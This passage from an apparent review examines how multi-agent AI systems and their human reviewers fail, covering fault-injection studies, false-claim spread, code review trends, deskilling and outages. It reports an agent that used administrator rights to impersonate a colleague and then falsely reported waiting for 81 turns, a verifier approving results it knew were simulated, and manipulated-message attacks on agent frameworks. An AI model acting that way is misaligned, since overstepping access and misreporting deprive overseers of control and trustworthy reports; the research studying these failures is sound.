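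Warning users about the specific case has the most direct support. Dratsch had suggested showing users the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

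The true benefit could be small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The lights also may not work as well on natural errors. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT goes wrong on its own, the other models may have the same weakness, and the light may be green despite the error. A test with ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how much of the benefit remains.

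### From the laboratory to routine work

The most important difference between these experiments and routine work is that the AI fails less often in routine work. In the coding study, two-thirds of the agent's first versions were defective. If the payment desk's agents are wrong in 1% of cases, a clerk will see about 100 proposals for every error. Alertness fades soon after a visible failure, which suggests that the clerk would catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the laboratory. Bainbridge's argument supports the same conclusion.

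Other differences between the laboratory and real work could raise the catch rate. One participant in the coding study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more serious work more carefully. A real clerk may know a customer's habits, can ask a colleague, and may have to explain a wrong payment the next day. But real work can allow much less time. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, whereas the Chinese specialists who read the chatbot's reports spent about three minutes with each patient. Since some of these differences could raise the catch rate and others could lower it, a laboratory result is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a particular workplace.

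Experiments that last an afternoon also cannot measure changes over months, such as the gradual relaxation of checks that Rasmussen described or people's loss of the ability to do the work without AI. They do not show what happens when several reviewers work in sequence and each assumes that another has looked carefully.

If the bank adds letters with known errors to the queue to make the safety boundary visible, it can also use them to measure its clerks' catch rate, as long as the software prevents any planted case from becoming a payment. Five planted errors a week among 3,000 cases would give 100 after 20 weeks. If the clerks caught 40 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 20%, provided the planted errors look like the agents' real mistakes and the clerks cannot recognise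 them as tests.

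## Experiments that inject faults into groups of AI agents

Fault injection means introducing a chosen fault into a system to measure how the system responds. Engineers used it on computer hardware long before anyone built AI agents, and researchers now use it to test groups of agents. A bank can similarly plant known errors in its clerks' queue to find out how well they check, but researchers can rerun a group of agents on the same task as often as they like.

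### How such an experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how wrong account numbers affect the payment desk. In the first run, called the clean run, the two agents process 100 letters undisturbed and get 80 right. In the second run they get the same letters, but a program between them changes one digit of each account number before the record reaches the proposing agent. If the agents now get 48 of the 80 letters from the clean run's successes wrong, the desk has lost 60% of its successes to the fault. Without the clean run, the researcher would also blame the fault for letters that the agents get wrong anyway.

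In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this measure and run each combination of task, model and fault three times, because agents vary from run to run. They also pass the clean run's messages, unchanged, through the same intercepting program, so the program cannot cause the difference.

The researcher also chooses where the fault enters. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it entered through a request for work, an observation returned by a software tool, or the handoff of finished evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. A trace of every message then shows whether the fault arrived, whether it changed what an agent did, and whether the task failed. Not every fault makes the task fail. Of the 16,200 faults scheduled in the main experiment, 318 never arrived. Another 1,457 runs succeeded even though the trace showed that the fault had disturbed the agents'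 work.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, who adapted the epidemic equations to AI agents, also tested how a false claim spreads through six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In groups of three or four agents, they added an outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent became infected, meaning that its output relied on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some of the fully infected groups included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

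That result is less alarming than it sounds because the notice sat in an agent's own instructions, which the agent is supposed to follow. The test shows how reliably a group passes on what one member takes for granted, more than whether agents believe a doubtful claim they read. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, the rate at which it reached the final result was near zero in most settings, but 47% for one framework on multi-step calculations. Messages that the researchers had manipulated corrupted the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

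For the payment desk, this confirms that the rate of accidental errors is a poor guide to the error rate under attack. A team that tested only plain errors would have concluded that most of these frameworks were nearly immune.

How far a false claim spread depended as much on which agent it started with as on what it said. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, arrange their agents in a star, with a supervisor at the center and workers around it. In LangGraph, a false claim that started with the supervisor infected 100% of the group, while one that started with a worker infected 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

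The supervisor may filter what the workers tell it, but some of the apparent protection may instead come from workers that stayed idle. LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time, so a worker that it never calls on cannot spread anything. In a group of four, one infected worker already makes up 25%. If these rates are shares of agents, as in the main test, then in many runs even the worker with the false claim cannot have used it.

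Xie and colleagues also varied when a correction arrived. A correction at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at the fourth step after 2.9 rounds, and one at the sixth after 3.9. The later a correction arrives, the more work has to be undone. If the reading agent's wrong number has already gone into a proposal, a reply to the customer and a note on the account, somebody has to find it in all three places. The researchers call this pattern "consensus inertia" and argue that a group resists correction more as it builds on an error. Their measure does not show resistance, because it counts the contaminated work produced before the correction, which would grow with every step of delay even if the agents accepted the correction at once.

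### Messages that arrive late, incomplete or not at all

An error can also arise as a message passes between two agents that are both working properly. Zhou and colleagues studied this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which covered online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They used three workflows and three models, and they dropped messages, delayed them past their deadline, resent old ones, or altered or removed content. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

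More worryingly, the agents sometimes carried on after a fault with no rejection, stop or other immediate signal. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total, and this happened in 20.7% of them. The rate depended heavily on the fault.

| What happened to the message | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence never arrived | 0% |
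| Evidence missed its deadline | 0% |
| Request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Old evidence arrived in place of new | 10.0% |
| Evidence arrived with altered content | 26.3% |
| Evidence arrived with parts missing | 76.2% |

Ordinary software can detect a missing message because the next agent is left waiting, but an incomplete message can pass as a normal one. In one run, the evidence had lost three required fields, and the agent assigned to verify it accepted what remained. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, likewise reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

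Zhou and colleagues graded strictly. In that example, the final answer matched the expected one, but they counted the run as a failure because the evidence behind the answer was incomplete. A bank might well agree with this rule, since an auditor will want to see the letter as well as the right account number. But because some of the failures in this experiment are correct answers without proper support, the failure rates don't measure how often the final answer was wrong.

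Recovery from a fault depended largely on whether the agents could get the lost information again. In the shop-administration tasks, agents look up tables in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs with one of the models in which an observation from this loop went missing. In 82 of them the agents later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the final handoff was lost instead on the same tasks, after the loop had ended, the agents made no further lookups and none of the 110 runs succeeded.

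Replacing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, whereas switching to the most tolerant of the three workflows rescued 19% to 27%. One would expect this when messages fail to arrive, because a better model would still lack the information in them.

### Why two experiments disagree about hierarchies

The workflow that Zhou and colleagues call flat completed 53.0% of its tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. An earlier study had put hierarchies first. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems, so that it produced plausible mistakes in programming, arithmetic, translation or the evaluation of texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones.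 (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for two ways of introducing errors, but the ranking is the same.)

The two teams use the same names for different arrangements.

| Name | Huang and colleagues' arrangement | Performance lost | Zhou and colleagues' arrangement | Tasks completed despite faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or sequential | Three or five agents pass work one way | 23.7% | Planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker in a line | 3.3% |
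| Flat | Agents revise work back and forth | 10.5% | The same line, plus a direct link from worker to decision-maker | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | A senior agent sees answers from several others | 5.5% | One supervisor with one worker | 3.2% |

In each experiment, the arrangement with a spare source of information performed best. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the senior agent, which receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same sub-task and can discard a bad one. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy has one worker and therefore only one version, while their flat workflow has a second route for the evidence to reach the decision-maker.

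The kind of fault explains a smaller part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues studied wrong content, while many of Zhou and colleagues' faults removed evidence altogether. When Zhou and colleagues altered the evidence instead of removing it, the flat workflow's lead over the other two shrank by a little over a third, from about 66.5 percentage points to about 42.

A larger difference is where the wrong content came from. Zhou and colleagues altered the evidence on one route after the worker had sent a correct version down both. When the fault occurred before the routes divided, the flat workflow led by less than 0.7 points. Huang and colleagues put the fault in an agent, so everyone who read that agent's work got the same mistake. A second route from a faulty worker would deliver the wrong account number twice. The flat workflow would therefore probably do little better than a chain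 in Huang and colleagues' test. A judge with two independent answers should cope with losing one message in Zhou and colleagues' test. Nobody has yet tested either combination.

For a designer, the labels matter less than how many independent sources produce each piece of information and how many routes it can take afterwards. The payment desk has only one source, the reading agent, and only one route. Sending the record directly to the clerk as well would protect against damage to the proposing agent's message, but not against a misread letter. To catch a misreading, the clerk needs the letter itself.

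Huang and colleagues used two existing systems to represent each arrangement. These systems also differ in their prompts and number of agents, which may explain some of the gap between arrangements. In the two hierarchies, they made a debater and a problem-solver faulty, but never the senior agent. They did compare agents of different rank in one flat and one linear system, and found that faults in the agent that assigned the work did more damage than faults in the agent that carried it out. Xie and colleagues found the same in their star arrangements. The evidence that a hierarchy can tolerate a faulty subordinate therefore gives no reason to expect it to tolerate a faulty supervisor.

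### How well protective checks worked

Conspicuous errors are easier to stop. Huang and colleagues found that syntax errors did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one test, they raised the share of altered lines in a message from 40% to 60%, and three of the six systems did better because so much was now wrong that other agents asked for corrections. Systems occasionally did better with planted errors than without them, because an obvious mistake made the agents look again and they fixed an older mistake too.

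Because most errors are not obvious, Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector, an extra agent that read and corrected all messages. A faulty agent had reduced the success rate of a three-agent programming system from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding both checks raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

The figure may overstate how well the inspector catches errors that arise naturally. All agents in these systems run on the same model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that challenging works because each agent has much of the knowledge needed to do the others' jobs. The researchers chose the planted errors, so the inspector is not especially likely to make the same ones. But if the model makes an error because it misunderstands the task, an inspector running on the same model may misunderstand it too. A fairer test would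 collect the errors a system makes on its own and measure how many the inspector catches.

Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate protection, a layer of software that every message has to pass through. It divides each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer sends the message back to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. The designer chooses one of three modes for handling claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The fast mode labels them uncertain and forwards them, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.

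| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard that screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
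| Guard that restricts who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The second column matters because a workflow that stops halfway also avoids producing a false result. The last two guards did fairly well in the first column, but mostly by preventing the group from finishing. Claim tracking also has some weak spots that its averages don't show. For one framework and one type of manipulated message, the fast mode kept the claim out of the final result in only 58% of runs.

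Detecting a false claim had almost no effect unless the protective layer could also block it. When Xie and colleagues turned off only the blocking, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as the 2.2% without any protection. The group still used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected group. A bank that pays for an agent to flag doubtful records, but lets those records continue to the next step, could get very little benefit.

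The strict mode also needs a reference to check against. Xie and colleagues supplied a knowledge base they had built. The account number in a customer's letter has no such reference, because the letter is the only source. The layer could detect if an agent later changed the number, but not if the agent that read the letter had copied the crossed-out number.

Zhou and colleagues tested two simpler measures and found that each works on a different class of fault. The first resends lost requests and suppresses duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures, resending fixed 72 and checking fixed the other 34, with no overlap.

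Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy takes a route that the fault has not reached. In a sequential workflow, the combined measures raised successful runs from 0 to all 18 when the fault affected only the first handoff. When it also affected the replacement, none of the 18 succeeded. The flat workflow survived that fault by using its second route, but failed when the fault reached that route too. At a payment desk, asking the reading agent to resend its record would only repeat the mistake, but going back to the picture of the letter could correct it.

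Success rates can also hide weaknesses that a different fault would expose. In a smaller test, the flat workflow completed every task without any protection, even though an agent accepted bad evidence in 97% of the faulted runs. The second route compensated each time.

### Failures that nobody planted

Fault-injection experiments show what happens after something goes wrong, but the researcher chooses what goes wrong. To learn which failures agents produce by themselves, researchers have to read records of ordinary runs. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators to study 150 records closely and derive 14 types of failure. They then used these types to label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

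The 14 types fall into three categories. Some come from the system's design, such as when an agent ignores the task's specification or repeats a completed step. Others arise between agents, such as when one fails to ask for clarification or the group drifts away from the task. The rest concern verification, such as finishing too early or approving a wrong result. The types provide a useful vocabulary and show that many failures occur without a hostile message or a broken connection.

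Knowing the type of failure doesn't tell an engineer where to intervene, though, because the mistake to prevent can come long before the symptom. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. Instead of looking him up, the agent used its administrator rights to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

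Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. Among the errors whose position in the run they could determine, the median entered 18% of the way through. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The earliest error came before the marked step in 37 of these runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the errors, and invented facts or checks for another 26%.

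In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. The agents typically chose a different next step and kept the assumption that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

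These percentages describe only failed runs. When an agent notices contradictory evidence and corrects itself, the run usually succeeds and is left out of the sample. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore contradictory evidence across all runs. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to examine successful runs too.

The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with people. Its choice of the original error fell within one step of the decisive mistake that human annotators identified in 59% of the runs where the two could be compared. *MAESTRO* reports that its language-model judges sometimes disagreed about the cause of the same failure, which is a reason for caution.

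A simple text search, which does not depend on an annotator's judgment, showed that 26 of 58 runs of one system had ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the ordinary software connecting the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The rejected request in those 25 runs came from the coordinating agent, but the human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of them. An investigator who looks only at the agents can miss a fault in the software that connects them.

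### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments use tasks with a fixed goal and a known answer. In real work, a customer may send a second letter that cancels the first, or describe the problem so badly that two different corrections are reasonable. An agent that asks for clarification may then do better than one that finishes quickly, but in a benchmark without a customer, nobody can answer the agent's question.

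These experiments also lack real consequences. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so their records cannot show what it takes to reverse a payment or recall a message. A bank has to deal with whatever its agents have done, whereas a researcher can reset a simulated shop after each run.

We can also learn little from these experiments about agents that belong to different owners. Huang and colleagues' systems use one model for all their agents, and Zhou and colleagues built all three workflows with the same framework. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues derived their types of failure from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. When agents act for separate parties and keep information private, some of those types disappear and new ones arise. An agent that passes on everything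 it knows may be loyal to one party but breach another's confidence. A bank faces these conditions when its agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, and it may not be able to see the supplier's half of the trace.

These experiments include almost no people. Reid and colleagues also concentrate on how agents affect one another within a single organisation and largely set human collaboration aside. Multiplying separate results for agents and people may not fill this gap, because the agents may change how an error looks before it reaches a person. For example, if the agents pass on 90% of wrong account numbers and a clerk catches 40% of those, multiplication predicts that 54% will get through. But a crossed-out number is much easier to question in a letter than in a tidy proposal with reasons attached, so the clerk's catch rate may depend on which one they see. The bank could measure this by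 showing some clerks the reading agent's wrong record and others the finished proposal based on it, then comparing how many errors each group catches.

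## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Organisations give AI agents less freedom in everyday work than research prototypes have. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 agent systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

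Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Some teams let their agents read live systems but not change them, and others gave an agent only the access rights of the person using it. Such limits reduce how far an error can spread before someone can stop it, but they do not make that person likely to notice it.

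The survey answers only partly support the claim in the study's summary that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. About three-quarters chose human checking, 52% chose checking by another language model, and 42% chose fixed rules. The interviews support the claim better, because every team that used a language model as a judge also had people review its judgments. Two teams send experts the answers for which the judge's confidence is low, plus a random sample of those for which it is high. The random sample matters most for silent failures, because nothing else would lead anyone to look at a wrong answer when the judge's confidence is high.

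Even with a random sample of 31, the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%. This sample was not random, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. Because the analysis left out systems that had not reached a pilot, it can't show whether short runs helped these systems survive. The survey closed in October 2025, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

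### Who reviews the code

Software companies offer the best field data on how human checking changes as AI output grows, because their tools record who wrote, reviewed and approved each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

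The company's average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
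|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were about 310 later ones. People did more reviewing in total, and the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

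Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The simplest explanation is that automated review caught what people used to catch. Two other findings fit this explanation. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. Reviewers still gave AI-written changes some attention, leaving 9% more comments on them than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

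The flat rates could also mean that the measures stopped working. The merge rate is the share of changes that pass review, so it can stay level while the code gets worse if reviewers become more lenient. Changes are reverted only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The revert share can also fall while the number of reverts grows. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as without it, so the revert share fell by about a fifth even though users of the product were exposed to more bad changes.

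The most worrying figure is the number of bug fixes, which grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without access to the relevant records, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The data don't cover service outages or security incidents, and they can't show whether code is slowly becoming harder to understand. The company could resolve much of the uncertainty by having people fully review a random sample of automatically approved changes and count the defects.

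Human review is thinner at more than one company, though the pattern is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use throughout the period, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each pull request, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the detection tools found traces of AI use in any pull requests, so these people already worked with less review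 than their colleagues.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Projects would normally check newcomers more carefully.

Speed of approval is a poor substitute for these measures, because a quick approval may mean that the change was easy or that nobody read it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes by coding agents merged faster on average than human ones, whereas He and colleagues found that review of AI-written changes took about 20% longer. The first result may be partly due to agents getting smaller and simpler tasks, while the second comparison adjusted for the size and author of each change.

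### Detection after doctors get used to AI

People can take over from a failed AI component only if they can still do the work well without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that this ability had declined. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

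Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on randomly assigned days, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

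Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change noticeably, but too few were found to rule out a decline.

Critics offered other explanations. A clinician quoted in The Hospitalist said that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. Chance could explain a drop for any one doctor, since each did about 40 of these examinations before the change, but it is unlikely to explain the drop across all 19. Workload is a stronger objection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies,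 with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths even if AI had not been introduced. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that provides a useful comparison with the Polish study. Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure from the Polish study, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

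| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors included a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may have relied on it very little. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others had up to two more years of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

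Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, and that any effect may fade once AI is gone for good. If so, each study applies to a different kind of failure. A payment clerk who has worked with agents for weeks and must work by hand for one afternoon is in much the same position as a Polish doctor on an AI-free day. Even a loss that is only a habit would do harm that afternoon. A bank that withdraws its agents for months is closer to the Norwegian trial.

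In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this shift dangerous only if nobody preserves the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it.

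Trainees could be more vulnerable because they may never fully develop the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas, but it lists how they later perform without AI as the priority for future research.

### Dependence on a few providers

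Seventeen of the 20 teams in the study of deployed agents used closed models, and ten of those named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. An outage at one of these companies can therefore stop work at many other companies. An undated article on the Greek news site Insider.gr describes such a case, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and the programming tool Cursor all failed together. Complaints rose in the same minute on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages.

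Cursor's failure is the easiest to explain, because Cursor sends its users' requests to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other four services do not need one another to work. Insider.gr suggests that they share cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or the routing and naming systems that carry internet traffic, but it cites no confirmation from any provider. Complaints are also weak evidence of a shared cause. Someone whose own connection has failed may report every service they try, and people who lose one chatbot may rush to another and overload it. The providers' error logs would show which services went down and in what order.

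The shared layer can make a backup provider much less useful. Suppose a bank can switch between two model providers, each of which is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But if a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use, the bank will have no model for nearly nine hours a year. Adding a third provider on the same cloud would hardly help.

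Using several models also does not guarantee a backup. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that 59% of the systems in their survey used more than one model, but the teams they interviewed often did so to save money or to handle different tasks, such as speech and reasoning. A workflow that needs both models stops if either one fails, so the second model adds a point of failure.

Some teams also keep several models because an update can break a workflow that depended on the old model's behaviour. One team had to run old models alongside the new ones for this reason. Outage statistics don't capture this dependence because the service never goes down. A bank whose workflow broke this way would still see a working connection and a normal response time.

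### The outages of November 2026

Failures at several large American organisations over about a week in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI had caused them. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article, lists the causes that four operators gave.

| Operator | What happened | Cause the operator gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Users lost access to Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
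| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The longest nationwide halt to departing flights since September 2001 | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers could not use banking services | An internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks |
| United Airlines | Departing flights were late | A technology problem |

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. Officials said the events were not a coordinated cyberattack. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98% certain of this, though a day earlier he had suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

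A different link to AI soon emerged. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, and organisations were hurrying to repair these flaws before attackers could use them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA outage and the banking outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The scale of the work makes this plausible. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages.

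These statements may not all be independent. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress about the patches, and Warner's office may have learned of them from the same briefings. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays the newspaper's report, but the headline goes well beyond it, since the sources blamed the patching. Banks also have some reason to prefer this account, because an urgent repair against a dangerous new technology sounds better than ordinary carelessness.

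Patching does not appear in any of the four causes in the table, although Walker writes that most of the outages have been attributed to it. Chase's explanation is compatible with a patch, since a patch can introduce a bug. Microsoft's bug was months old, so a patch rushed out that week cannot have created it, though an earlier one might have. The FAA did not say in its statement what caused the flood of traffic.

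Other experts saw little connection between the events. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. She compared them to a broken traffic light that sends cars into the surrounding streets until the whole area is blocked. At Microsoft, the reduced capacity and extra traffic overwhelmed servers as they were recovering. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that people generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

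Downdetector's figures support both impressions. It received nearly 6 million American complaints in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year, but it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. The number of complaints depends on how many people an outage affects, so one failure at a very large service can produce a record week. A one-year high is also not unusual in itself, since every year has a highest week.

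Outages can also have a common cause when the affected systems share no software. David Woods, the engineer who developed the idea of graceful extensibility, told Walker that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and tests to work faster and more cheaply. If flaws found by AI put every bank under the same pressure, the banks could make unrelated mistakes in the same month. Fong-Jones could then be right about how the failures happened, and Arora about why there were so many at once.

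Each operator's change records could show whether a patch was responsible. Investigators would need to know what engineers had installed on the component in the hours before it failed, whether that update fixed a flaw found by AI, and whether removing it restored the service. They would also need to know when the bug entered the code, particularly at Microsoft. Finding the same supplier's patch in several of the records would be strong evidence of a direct connection.

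Proving that haste was to blame also requires knowing how many patches caused no trouble. Suppose a bank normally installs 500 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, so it has one outage every two months on average. If it installs 5,000 a month with the same care, it can expect five outages a month. Only a rise in the failure rate per patch would show that testing had become worse. Better testing would address careless patching, but if the cause is higher volume, the bank might need to install the most urgent patches first and spread out the others. Installing fewer patches would not necessarily be safer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, telling Forlini that the closure is disruptive but a collapse is worse.

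### The limits of incident databases

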